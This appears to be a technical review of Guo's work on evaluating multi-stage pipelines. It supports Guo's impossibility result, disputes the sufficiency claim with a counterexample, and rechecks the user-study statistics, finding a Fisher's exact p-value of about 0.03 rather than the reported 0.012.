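The impossibility part is correct. If a score averages two stage qualities, then 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.7, and so do 0.5 and 0.9. Any other continuous formula also gives some different pairs the same score. Removing an interior point leaves a square connected but splits an interval in two, so no continuous function can give every point of the square its own value in an interval. A standard theorem in topology extends this to $k$ stages and $k-1$ scores.

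The sufficiency claim is wrong as stated, because Guo proves only that $k$ independent scores distinguish nearby combinations of qualities, not all combinations. For example, one score could be the average of two stages' qualities and the other the average of their squares. These scores are independent in Guo's sense because their gradients point in different directions almost everywhere. But qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 give scores of 0.7 and 0.53 in either order, so we can't tell from the scores which stage is weaker.

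The theorem also assumes that each stage has a single quality independent of the other stages. In the exclusive-or example, neither signal has a fixed value independent of the other. The theorem doesn't rule out using one loss function throughout a pipeline, because scoring the forecast after every stage gives $k$ credits rather than one number. However, those credits describe only one order of the stages. A full account of five stages and their interactions requires 31 numbers, one for each nonempty subset of the stages.

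Guo's experiments support the practical concern about single scores. On 500 questions, a widely used score for whether answers are faithful to the retrieved documents fell from 0.88 to 0.71 with worse retrieval and to 0.74 with a weaker generator, so a low score doesn't identify the faulty stage. In a small user study, 9 of 11 practitioners given separate stage scores identified both faults in a pipeline, compared with 3 of 11 given the usual combined scores. Guo reports a p-value of 0.012, below the study's corrected threshold of 0.017, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.03, which is above the threshold.
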